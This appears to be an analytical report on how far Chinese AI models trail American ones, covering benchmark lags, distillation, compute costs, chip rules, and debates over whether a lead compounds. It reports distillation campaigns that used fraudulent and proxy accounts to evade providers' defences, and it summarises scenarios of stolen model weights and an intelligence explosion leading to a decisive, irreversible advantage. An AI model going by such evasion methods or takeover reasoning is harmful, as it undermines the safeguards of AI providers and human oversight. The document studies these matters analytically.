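The best-known early estimate came from Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, in a podcast published on 3 April 2024. He said China was two years behind and partly blamed American chip controls. Reports of his remark vary. Digital Commerce 360 (2024) quoted him as saying "probably two years" and described the American lead as slight, while Sun (2024), in *Chinese Firms Lag Behind U.S. Peers in AI ‘By Two Years’*, reported "at least two years".

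Most of the people around that statement had an interest in it. The host, Nicolai Tangen, ran Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Its *Alibaba co-founder and Chair* (2024) put the fund's stake in Alibaba at almost 2%, worth $3.5 billion. The South China Morning Post reported the statement in *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development ‘by two years’*. Alibaba owned the newspaper, and Fortune's *Joe Tsai* notes that Tsai chairs its board. Still, a chairman gains little by telling investors that his company's products are out of date, so the remark was at least partly against his interest.

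In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in an essay on DeepSeek and export controls that DeepSeek-V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. In March, Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, told Reuters that a gap of six to nine months had shrunk to about three in some core technologies. In June, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, estimated that China was three to six months behind.

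Others described the gap without giving a figure. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only months behind, closer than people had thought a year or two before, according to a Russian report of the interview, CNews' *Китай отстает от США в ИИ на пару месяцев* (2026). The report also cites Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who said in November 2025 that the United States was not far ahead. Chinese developers were more pessimistic about their own prospects. Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team told a conference in Beijing that the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years was below 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

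The last column of the table gives the lag on the ECI at the time of each statement, based on the scores behind Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries. The lower figure is the time since the release of the first American model that scored above the best Chinese model, and the higher figure is the time since the release of the last American model that the best Chinese model had matched.

| Date | Speaker | Estimate | Speaker's interest | Months behind on the ECI |
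|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai, Alibaba | Two years | Needs American chips; also has AI services to sell | About 13 or more |
| January 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 7 to 10 months, for DeepSeek-V3 | Competes with DeepSeek; wanted tighter chip controls | 1 to 5 |
| March 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | 3 months in some core technologies | Runs a Chinese AI company | 3 to 6 |
| June 2025 | David Sacks, White House | 3 to 6 months | Defended a looser policy on chip exports | 3 to 6 |
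| November 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | "Not far ahead" (no figure) | Sells chips and wanted Chinese customers | 7 to 8 |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Perhaps only months | Competes with Chinese developers | 9 to 10 |
| January 2026 | Justin Lin, Alibaba | Under 20% chance of overtaking in 3 to 5 years | Builds Qwen; short of computing power | 9 to 10 |
| January 2026 | Yao Shunyu, Tencent | 3 to 5 years to catch up | Leads a Chinese company's AI research | 9 to 10 |

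### Whether testimony adds anything

Lee's and Sacks's figures add little to the benchmarks. Both fall within the range an outsider could have computed from public scores, and both came after R1 had made a short lag the conventional view. Some sources also repeat published figures as if they were new estimates. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the same figure Bloomberg Intelligence had drawn from LiveBench a few days earlier.

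Tsai's estimate of two years looks too long. The ECI data start in 2023, so they cannot be used to test whether Chinese models were two years behind at the time of the podcast. But the estimate was wrong as a forecast of how long they would take to catch up with the American models of the time. DeepSeek-V2 tied with GPT-4 five weeks after the podcast, and by the end of December 2024 DeepSeek-V3 had passed every American model that was on the market when Tsai spoke.

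When Hassabis and Huang said the gap was small, the ECI lag was longer than it had been in the spring. Neither man was wrong, since "months" can mean four or ten, but the word was too vague to show that the measured lag had widened.

Amodei's essay used training dates, which no benchmark contains. He wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay and that DeepSeek had trained V3 in November or December 2024. These dates put the models seven to ten months apart. Their releases, in June and late December 2024, were six months apart. The gaps differ because Anthropic waited roughly two to five months after training to release its model, while DeepSeek waited a few weeks at most. Only Anthropic could have known when it trained Sonnet. The date for V3 was a claim about a competitor, and a longer lag suited Amodei's argument that DeepSeek had not overturned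 the American lead.

Amodei's estimate also concerns V3, an ordinary model, while the ECI range in the table reflects R1, which DeepSeek released nine days before his essay. So Amodei and Lee could both be right, even though one figure is about three times the other.

Speakers at the Beijing conference said that American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger than China's and that Chinese companies had to devote most of their resources to current projects. Tang Jie of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, warned that the gap might be widening, in the same week that Zhipu raised money on the Hong Kong stock market. His warning is more credible because pessimism could have discouraged investors, though complaints about chips can also be an appeal for government help. Hassabis instead saw the main obstacle as a research culture better at scaling known ideas than at inventing new ones,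 and he estimated that invention was about 100 times harder than copying.

Forecasts about overtaking do not measure how far behind a company is. Lin's scepticism would prove correct even if a Chinese company stayed four months behind for the next five years.

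## How followers catch up

A developer that comes second doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's work. It may know in advance that an idea works, read how others carried it out, start from weights someone else has trained, or collect answers from a stronger model. It also trains later, when better methods have made the same capability cheaper. Governments can restrict some of these channels much more easily than others.

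### Knowing that something works

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it kept the training method secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek nevertheless had a similar model on its website ten weeks later. OpenAI had revealed one fact, that training a model to reason at length is worthwhile.

Suppose that ten approaches to a problem look equally promising and only one works. A developer trying them in random order needs 5.5 attempts on average. If a rival's announcement narrows the choice to three, the average falls to two. If the developer learns only that one of the ten works, the average stays at 5.5, but it can more easily justify the expense because it knows the search can succeed.

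Export rules cannot stop competitors from learning what a product can do once a company sells it. But the ten weeks probably exaggerate the effect of that knowledge, because DeepSeek was already working on a relevant problem. It had published work on training models to solve mathematics problems in February 2024.

### Published methods

Papers pass on the recipe. DeepSeek's paper on R1 explains how the company taught the model to reason. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempted solutions, and a program checks their final answers and gives each attempt a reward, r. Training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage, A:

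A = (r − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

If two of eight attempts are right (r = 1) and six are wrong (r = 0), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from them. The developer therefore needs problems that the model can solve some of the time.

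DeepSeek had introduced this method in February 2024 as a simpler version of one that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. When DeepSeek published R1, any American company could read the details too. A published method therefore narrows the gap only if the follower gains more from it than the leader does. Papers also leave things out. DeepSeek, for example, released R1's weights but not its training data.

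### Downloadable weights

A company that downloads an open-weight model can use all of its capabilities that same day, paying only to run it. The company can also train the model further, but it does not learn how to build the next one.

Early on, Chinese developers drew on Meta's open-weight Llama models. In November 2023, the Chinese company 01.AI released Yi-34B, and outside developers noticed that it was built like Llama, with two components renamed. 01.AI acknowledged using Llama's architecture but said it had trained the weights itself. In Epoch AI's table, Yi-34B has an ECI score of 117.4, four points above the largest Llama 2 model, although 01.AI used about a quarter less computing power to train it. The shared architecture can't explain why Yi-34B scored higher, so 01.AI's own work on data and training must have mattered too.

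By 2025, American companies were building on Chinese models. In February, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 which it had trained further to answer questions on topics censored in China. By May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI, compared with 140.8 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

After this reversal, a leading Chinese developer has little to gain from downloading American weights, because the most capable American models are closed and the best open ones are Chinese. Other channels must explain how it stays within months of the American frontier.

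### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI has estimated the lag of open-weight models twice. AISI, the British institute, has estimated it for cyber tasks alone.

| Estimate | Period | Lag in months | When an open model counts as having caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 | The difference in scores is not statistically significant |
| Epoch AI, general | January to May 2026 | 4 | It wins in at least 5% of simulated re-runs |
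| Epoch AI, general | January to May 2026 | 6 | Its score is strictly higher |
| AISI, cyber | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 | |
| AISI, cyber | Afterwards | 4 to 7 | |

For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI drew new samples at random from its benchmark results, refitted the whole index to each sample, and counted how often the open model came out ahead of an older closed one. The open model counted as having caught up if it was ahead in at least one sample in 20. This test is lenient, and an open model with fewer results tends to pass it sooner because its score varies more between samples.

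The gap in points suggests that six months is the more accurate estimate. The gap averaged 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months.

Epoch AI calls the 2026 lag slightly larger than the earlier one, but the increase from three months to four is weak evidence of a change. Its detailed result for the earlier period was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and it calculated the two lags differently. AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Open models may have gained on cyber tasks while falling slightly further behind in general, although AISI's two ranges overlap.

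Epoch AI also says its 2026 estimate may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones and the leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models.

### Why three months and seven months can both hold

Epoch AI found that open models trailed by three months and Chinese models by seven, on the same index and over nearly the same years. Much of the difference comes from Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released on 23 July 2024, about a month after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the most capable closed model. Llama scored 128 and Claude 130, which Epoch AI treated as equal, so open models had no lag for the next seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini. The best Chinese models at that time were about as good as GPT-4 and were five to 16 months behind, depending on which American model is used as the reference point.

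The tie rules differ too. Under the one-point rule of the US-China comparison, Llama's two-point deficit would not have counted as a tie.

The averaging method can matter as much as the choice of models. Epoch AI averaged the open-weight lag over ECI scores, giving each point of progress equal weight, but averaged the US-China lag over days. Suppose a follower is 12 months behind throughout a year in which the frontier gains one point, then three months behind throughout a year in which the frontier gains nine. Its average lag is 7.5 months over days, but only 3.9 months over points, or (1 × 12 + 9 × 3)/10. Actual frontier progress was a little like this, slow in the year after GPT-4 and fast once reasoning models arrived.

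Since January 2026, the leading open-weight models and the leading Chinese models have been nearly the same group. Every open-weight model that led Epoch AI's table between January and May 2026 was Chinese, and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored below the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which came out on the same day. The open-weight lag of four months, or six under the strict rule, therefore also estimates China's lag in early 2026.

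### A stronger model's outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends many questions to the stronger model (the teacher), discards the poor answers, and trains its own model (the student) to reproduce the rest. For each word in an answer, the training adds a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's word. The penalty is 0.7 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%, so training changes the student most where it was least likely to write the teacher's word.

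This passes on habits, such as how to break a problem into steps or when to use a software tool, but not knowledge that never appears in the teacher's answers. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation, notes that the process can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for computing power. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that its attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

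Distillation is legal and common outside China too. The dispute is about consent, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models.

### The accusations and the denials

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025, days after R1 came out. In February 2026, according to Lawfare, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been victims of distillation campaigns. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese laboratories and its Claude models, through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

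The American government took up the complaint in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to avoid detection. PC Gamer reported that China's embassy called the claim "pure slander".

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names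 six Chinese AI firms* reported that the agencies also listed the American models each company had targeted and described how each had disguised its requests.

The agencies also inferred from the scale of the campaigns that distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI, according to CyberScoop. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents partly supports this inference. Beijing encourages distillation, mainly to put small, cheap models into factories, but NDTV reports that the government documents contain no instructions for companies to distil American models.

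The Chinese companies' denials are narrower than they first appear. Moonshot told China's National Business Daily in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, which could be true even if Moonshot had also trained the model on Claude's answers. DeepSeek wrote in its R1 paper that it had not deliberately included OpenAI's outputs in the final stage of the base model's main training, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. When American officials raised distillation at meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

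The accusers also have a stake in the dispute, since OpenAI and Anthropic compete with these developers. Their counts come from their own records, which outsiders can't check. Large-scale distillation probably took place, because several American companies reported it separately and three agencies added details about each firm. That evidence doesn't establish how much the Chinese models gained from it.

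### How much distillation helps

DeepSeek published the clearest experiment, with its own R1 as the teacher. It improved two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, one of Alibaba's smaller models, by different methods. It trained one copy to reason by trial and error, using the reward method described above, and the other on about 800,000 examples it had prepared, mostly with R1.

| Benchmark | Trained by trial and error | Trained on R1's outputs | R1 itself |
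|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

On AIME, distillation closed more than three-quarters of the gap to R1 that remained after trial-and-error training, and on LiveCodeBench it closed about two-thirds. The distilled model still scored below R1 on all four tests. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is cheap and effective, but that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more trial-and-error training.

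This experiment probably shows distillation at its most effective, because DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning text, while the American companies hide or shorten their models' reasoning. It is also hard to explain R1 as a copy of o1, since users never saw the raw reasoning that DeepSeek would have needed to imitate.

Papers found by Reuters show that Chinese researchers use American models to produce training data. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, used GPT-4o mini to translate them, and trained a Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan were still using GPT-4o, which was then almost two years old. Training data from a model that old can make a small model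 more useful but can't bring a flagship model to the frontier, so these papers don't show how much DeepSeek or Moonshot gained from using American models.

The amount of text doesn't show how much distillation helped either. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Ten billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than 0.1% of that, so distillation can't have replaced the main training. But 800,000 examples were enough to greatly improve Qwen2.5-32B, so a small amount of well-chosen text can make a large difference in the last stages of training.

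Insiders disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many months distillation has taken off the gap. Producing one would require training a flagship model twice, with and without American models' outputs, which no company has an incentive to do.

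### Training compute and the cost of following

Computing power, or compute, is the main measurable cost of a training run. For models of this kind, the number of arithmetic operations is roughly

6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Multiplying those 37 billion parameters by 14.8 trillion training tokens, and by 6 operations per parameter per token, gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for V3.

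The table below gives estimates in units of 10^24 operations, from the data behind Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries.

| Model | Release | Compute (10^24 operations) | Epoch AI's confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | Likely | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 | Confident | 139.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 33 | Likely | 141.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 | Confident | 141.8 |
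| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 | Confident | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 145.1 |

By a speculative estimate, OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute for GPT-5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2 Thinking. That ratio overstates how much compute a follower saves, because Kimi K2 Thinking scored five points lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the updated R1 are a fairer comparison because their scores were almost the same. DeepSeek reached that score three months after Anthropic, with about an eighth of the compute.

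Three months of general progress can't account for that. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a developer that waited three months would save only about a quarter of the compute. The rest of the difference could come from DeepSeek's design, which uses few parameters at a time, or from what DeepSeek learned from others. Anthropic may also have optimised for work that the ECI captures poorly, or the estimates may contain errors.

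The compute used for two American models suggests that following was not the main reason DeepSeek used so little. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached R1's level with nearly the same compute, although OpenAI could use its own stronger models as teachers. xAI used about 120 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2 Thinking, and Grok 4 scored 2.4 points higher. Frontier developers differ widely in how much compute they use, whatever their country.

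The training costs are small by the industry's standards. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report put training at 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. At the same efficiency and price, R1 would have cost about $7 million and GPT-5 about $110 million. DeepSeek warned that its figure left out earlier research and experiments. A follower can avoid some of those costs when someone else has already found out what doesn't work, so the true saving may be larger than the table suggests. On these numbers, a company with a tenth of the leader's training compute could stay within months of the frontier in 2025.

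### The restrictions of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, the United States and its AI companies restricted two of these channels at nearly the same time. American developers strengthened their defences against distillation, and Anthropic published an account of its measures in October, according to Tom's Hardware. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside the United States. Chinese developers had been renting such chips without importing them. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad had been decisive for the development of Kimi K3.

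If these channels were important, the Chinese lag should grow. Press reports in late November suggested that it would, but some of their claims are much better supported than others. The main source is a Reuters report, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

| Claim | Reported by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 | Reuters | Two unnamed people |
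| Defences against distillation were part of the reason | Reuters | One of those two people |
| GLM-5.5 could slip to early 2027 or later | Reuters | The same person |
| Kimi K4 could slip to about mid-2027 | Reuters | One unnamed person's estimate, if Moonshot loses all overseas computing |
| Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia | The Information | Moonshot declined to comment |
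| Asian data centres have spare capacity after the new rules | Bloomberg | Relayed by Tom's Hardware |
| DeepSeek is struggling with American models' hidden reasoning | The Information | Relayed by Tom's Hardware |
| Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind | Tom's Hardware | No named source or calculation |

The missed release of GLM-5.5 is the best-supported claim, but its cause is less certain. Tom's Hardware attributed the delay to reduced access to chips. Reuters' source instead blamed defences against distillation, and said only that the chip rule could delay the model further. The source's account is more plausible, because the rule had been in force for barely a week and gave existing data-centre operators 90 days to obtain licences. GLM-5.5 is also designed to have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the 750-billion-parameter model on which Z.ai built GLM-5.4,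 and an increase of that size could cause delays on its own.

The nine-month figure is the weakest because Tom's Hardware did not explain how it reached it. It started from an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September, and raised it to nine. Longer gaps between releases could produce an increase of about that size. A developer's newest flagship is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12 months. The average lag therefore grows by three months even if each new model comes as close to the frontier as the last one did. But this holds for a single developer, and other Chinese companies would release models in the meantime.

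The chip rule could affect future models more than those of 2025. It requires a licence for more than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. At the speed per chip that DeepSeek achieved with V3, training a model like Kimi K2 Thinking on 750 chips would take about six and a half months, and training one like GPT-5 would take more than eight years. A company that stayed below the threshold at a single site could therefore train a model like China's leading ones of late 2025, but could not match the scale of the American frontier that year.

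Moonshot is particularly exposed to the new rule, according to Reuters, because it rents the computing power for its training and prefers overseas providers. One unnamed person said that Moonshot had already increased its efforts to rent chips in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. The person also said that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta as access to those from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder. If that is true, it undermines Moonshot's suggestion that it doesn't depend on distillation, and it shows that American companies can stop this distillation only if all of them with strong models act.

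Chinese companies also kept releasing models. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. Z.ai claimed that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. The grace period for existing data-centre contracts runs until mid-February 2027, so the chip rule's effect on the measured lag is very unlikely to appear before that spring's models.

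## Why a lead might compound and why it might erode

If AI systems take over AI research, the country with the best systems may pull away from all the others, but a lead may never last long enough to matter if knowledge keeps spreading between developers. The measurements from 2023 to 2025 cannot by themselves show which will happen, because the argument for a compounding lead concerns a period that had not yet begun.

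### From automated research to a decisive lead

On 4 June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, released a book-length manuscript called *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, could arrive as soon as 2027. According to Lawfare, he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis.

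Aschenbrenner's chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, explains why he thought a lead would compound. The process starts when AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. A company can then run a huge number of copies day and night, which speeds up its research, and the better systems that result speed it up again. Aschenbrenner calls this an intelligence explosion. He thought it would lead to superintelligence, meaning systems much smarter than the smartest people, which would then accelerate every other field of research, including weapons.

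Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. By his account, the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours without an advantage in numbers, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's 20 or 30, which fits his claim that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive.

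Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of a few months could be decisive, but only in a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within months. The leader might then win before deploying its systems widely, for example by hacking an opponent's forces. For a three-month lead to be worth 20 years of ordinary progress, research would have to run 80 times faster than normal.

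In his argument, a lead starts to compound only once research is automated, so a lead that shrank in 2024, when people still did most of the research, is compatible with it.

### What Aschenbrenner expected of China

Aschenbrenner thought the best Chinese models of mid-2024 were at most comparable to those of second-tier American companies. He pointed out that Yi-Large had reached GPT-4's level in users' votes, but more than a year after GPT-4's release. The ECI gives a similar lag for that spring. Aschenbrenner still expected that once China's government took AGI seriously, the country would become a serious competitor by building more than the United States and stealing American methods.

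He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip was only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip in performance per dollar. He expected electricity to limit the largest computing clusters more than chips would. In ten years, China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States' entire existing capacity.

Aschenbrenner saw better methods as the main American advantage. He attributed at least half of AI progress to them, and thought that within a few years the Western edge in methods could give as much advantage as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he considered security at American companies so weak that China could steal the methods. He rejected the objection that stolen methods are of little use without hands-on experience, arguing that Chinese teams already knew how to run large training projects and that someone could explain the key ideas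 in a one-hour call.

If China stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and it might reach superintelligence before the United States if it took fewer precautions.

*Situational Awareness* forecasts that the lead will last only if American companies secure their secrets and weights. Aschenbrenner feared that key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months. He wanted a lead of about two years so that the United States could spend perhaps six months of it on safety during the intelligence explosion, which a two-month lead would not allow.

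Aschenbrenner also warned that dismissing China would be like dismissing Google when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. A year and a half later, Google was putting up "a very serious fight". This comparison supports the case for erosion too, since he does not suggest that Google needed to steal anything to catch up.

### How two months become years of progress

AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, quantifies a compounding lead. It follows two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, which stands in for developers such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba.

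The scenario expresses the effect of automation as a multiplier on algorithmic progress, which covers better methods but not gains from more computing power. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take, so it is much lower than the speed-up in thinking or coding alone. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times faster, but its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI.

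In the fictional scenario "AI 2027", the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind its American rival OpenBrain in mid-2026, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. In February 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, which can triple the pace of algorithmic progress. By August, DeepCent is only two months behind, but its AI multiplies the pace of research by 10, while OpenBrain's multiplies it by 25. Overall, DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half as much computing power. OpenBrain's multiplier reaches about 50 in September, equal to a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week.

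Multiplying each lag by OpenBrain's multiplier during that time gives the gap in months of ordinary progress:

| Time in the scenario | DeepCent's lag | OpenBrain's multiplier | Gap in months of ordinary algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 6 months | About 1.5 | 9 |
| August 2027 | 2 months | 10 to 25 | 20 to 50 |
| October 2027 | 2 months | 25 to 50 | 50 to 100 |

In the scenario, the lag falls by two-thirds between mid-2026 and August 2027, while the gap at least doubles. The gap grows less when computing power is also counted, because the scenario attributes about half of all progress to computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate. Counted this way, the gap grows from about 7.5 months of ordinary progress to between 11 and 26 months in August 2027, and to between 26 and 51 months in October.

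These figures illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it, because the multipliers are the authors' own estimates. They describe their forecast as much less well grounded after 2026 and say the advances of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. They chose 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates were later.

The scenario also includes a limit on compounding. If ordinary research would run into diminishing returns after another five to ten years, a company with a multiplier of 100 would reach that point in 18 to 37 days. It would then slow down, and a follower could close the gap. The lead would become permanent only if the leader used it to do something irreversible before a follower caught up.

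A follower might also act before the leader's advantage compounds very far, so even a lead that looks decisive could end in an attack or a treaty. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, imagines America on course to reach superintelligence three months before China. He thinks China might then consider strikes on American data centres, although the same pressure could produce a deal.

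### The case that leads erode

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that leads in AI do not last. He criticises the idea that governments should drop safety rules to win a race, because without a lasting lead a country would accept permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

Supporters of the AI race argue that a lead will last because data centres cost so much that few rivals can afford them, export controls keep the best chips from competitors, and customers who have built one company's AI into their systems find it expensive to switch. Abiri replies that the measured lead shrank anyway. He cites Stanford's figures for MMLU, MATH and Arena. On Arena, the American lead fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

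China's gain was real, but these percentages overstate it. The Arena series also ends a month after DeepSeek released R1, when China's lag on the ECI was near its shortest.

Abiri is more persuasive when he compares the shrinking lead with the resources behind it. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. It also attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. The lead shrank despite these advantages, so money and computing infrastructure alone did not make it compound.

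His explanation starts with falling costs. The price of running a model dropped from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. Training a model to GPT-3's level cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. Falling costs help explain why any particular capability soon becomes available to followers. But the leader can use the same savings to train a better model, so they do not show that the gap closes.

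Abiri also points to the open exchange of research and to people changing jobs. About 66% of the foundation models released in 2023 were open, up from 44% the year before, but that count includes models of every quality, and the best American ones were closed. In 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had taken their first degree in China, but knowledge may flow in either direction when those researchers move.

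He cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies, which found that export controls did no harm to innovation and that the affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. The study does not establish whether Chinese AI developers had enough chips, which matters more for training frontier models.

### The reply from recursive improvement

Abiri concedes that sacrificing safety rules might be rational if a year of superiority were decisive, for instance by letting a country secure its critical infrastructure. The best reply to him is that automated research could make a one-year lead decisive. He attributes a version of this reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that AGI gives the first mover an advantage that grows through recursive improvement, while discoveries about safety help everyone.

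Abiri responds that early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology gave the countries that followed them lasting advantages, and he expects the same of early AI rules. This comparison does not address how an AI lead might compound, because an AI system that can do AI research speeds up work on better systems, while a stockpile of chemical weapons does not speed up research into better weapons. Abiri's measurements cannot show whether a lead would compound in this way either, because they end before such systems existed.

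Abiri and Aschenbrenner reach different conclusions, but both expect the lead to disappear if security stays weak. Abiri cites the theft of Agent-2 in the AI 2027 scenario as an example of how a race gives dangerous technology to a rival, and Aschenbrenner fears the same kind of theft. However, Aschenbrenner thinks companies can fix their security in time. They also disagree about whether even a brief lead could be decisive.

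### A leader and a follower in equations

A simple model shows what the dispute turns on. The leader gains g ECI points a year. The follower gains f points a year through its own work, plus λ points a year for every point by which it trails. The λ term stands for everything a follower gets from being behind, such as published methods and a stronger model's outputs. If G is the gap in points, it changes at the rate

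dG/dt = g − f − λG

The gap settles where this rate is zero:

G = (g − f)/λ

With illustrative values of g = 15, f = 10 and λ = 0.6, the gap settles at 5/0.6, or 8.3 points. The value of g is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured at the frontier. The leader gains 8.3 points in 6.7 months, which is the lag. The follower then gains 10 points a year from its own work and 5 from catching up, so it advances as fast as the leader but never overtakes it.

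The table shows where the gap settles if progress speeds up:

| Case | g | f | λ | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15 | 10 | 0.6 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Only the leader's rate doubles | 30 | 10 | 0.6 | 33.3 | 13.3 |
| Both countries' own rates double | 30 | 20 | 0.6 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| Both rates and λ double | 30 | 20 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 3.3 |

If automation helps only the leader, the gap in points quadruples and the lag doubles. If it speeds up both countries' own research equally, the lag stays at 6.7 months but the gap doubles. The gap stays the same only if catching up also becomes twice as fast. That could happen if the follower's AI systems help it reproduce the leader's methods. It is less likely if the follower is short of chips, because it could know a method and still lack the computing power to use it.

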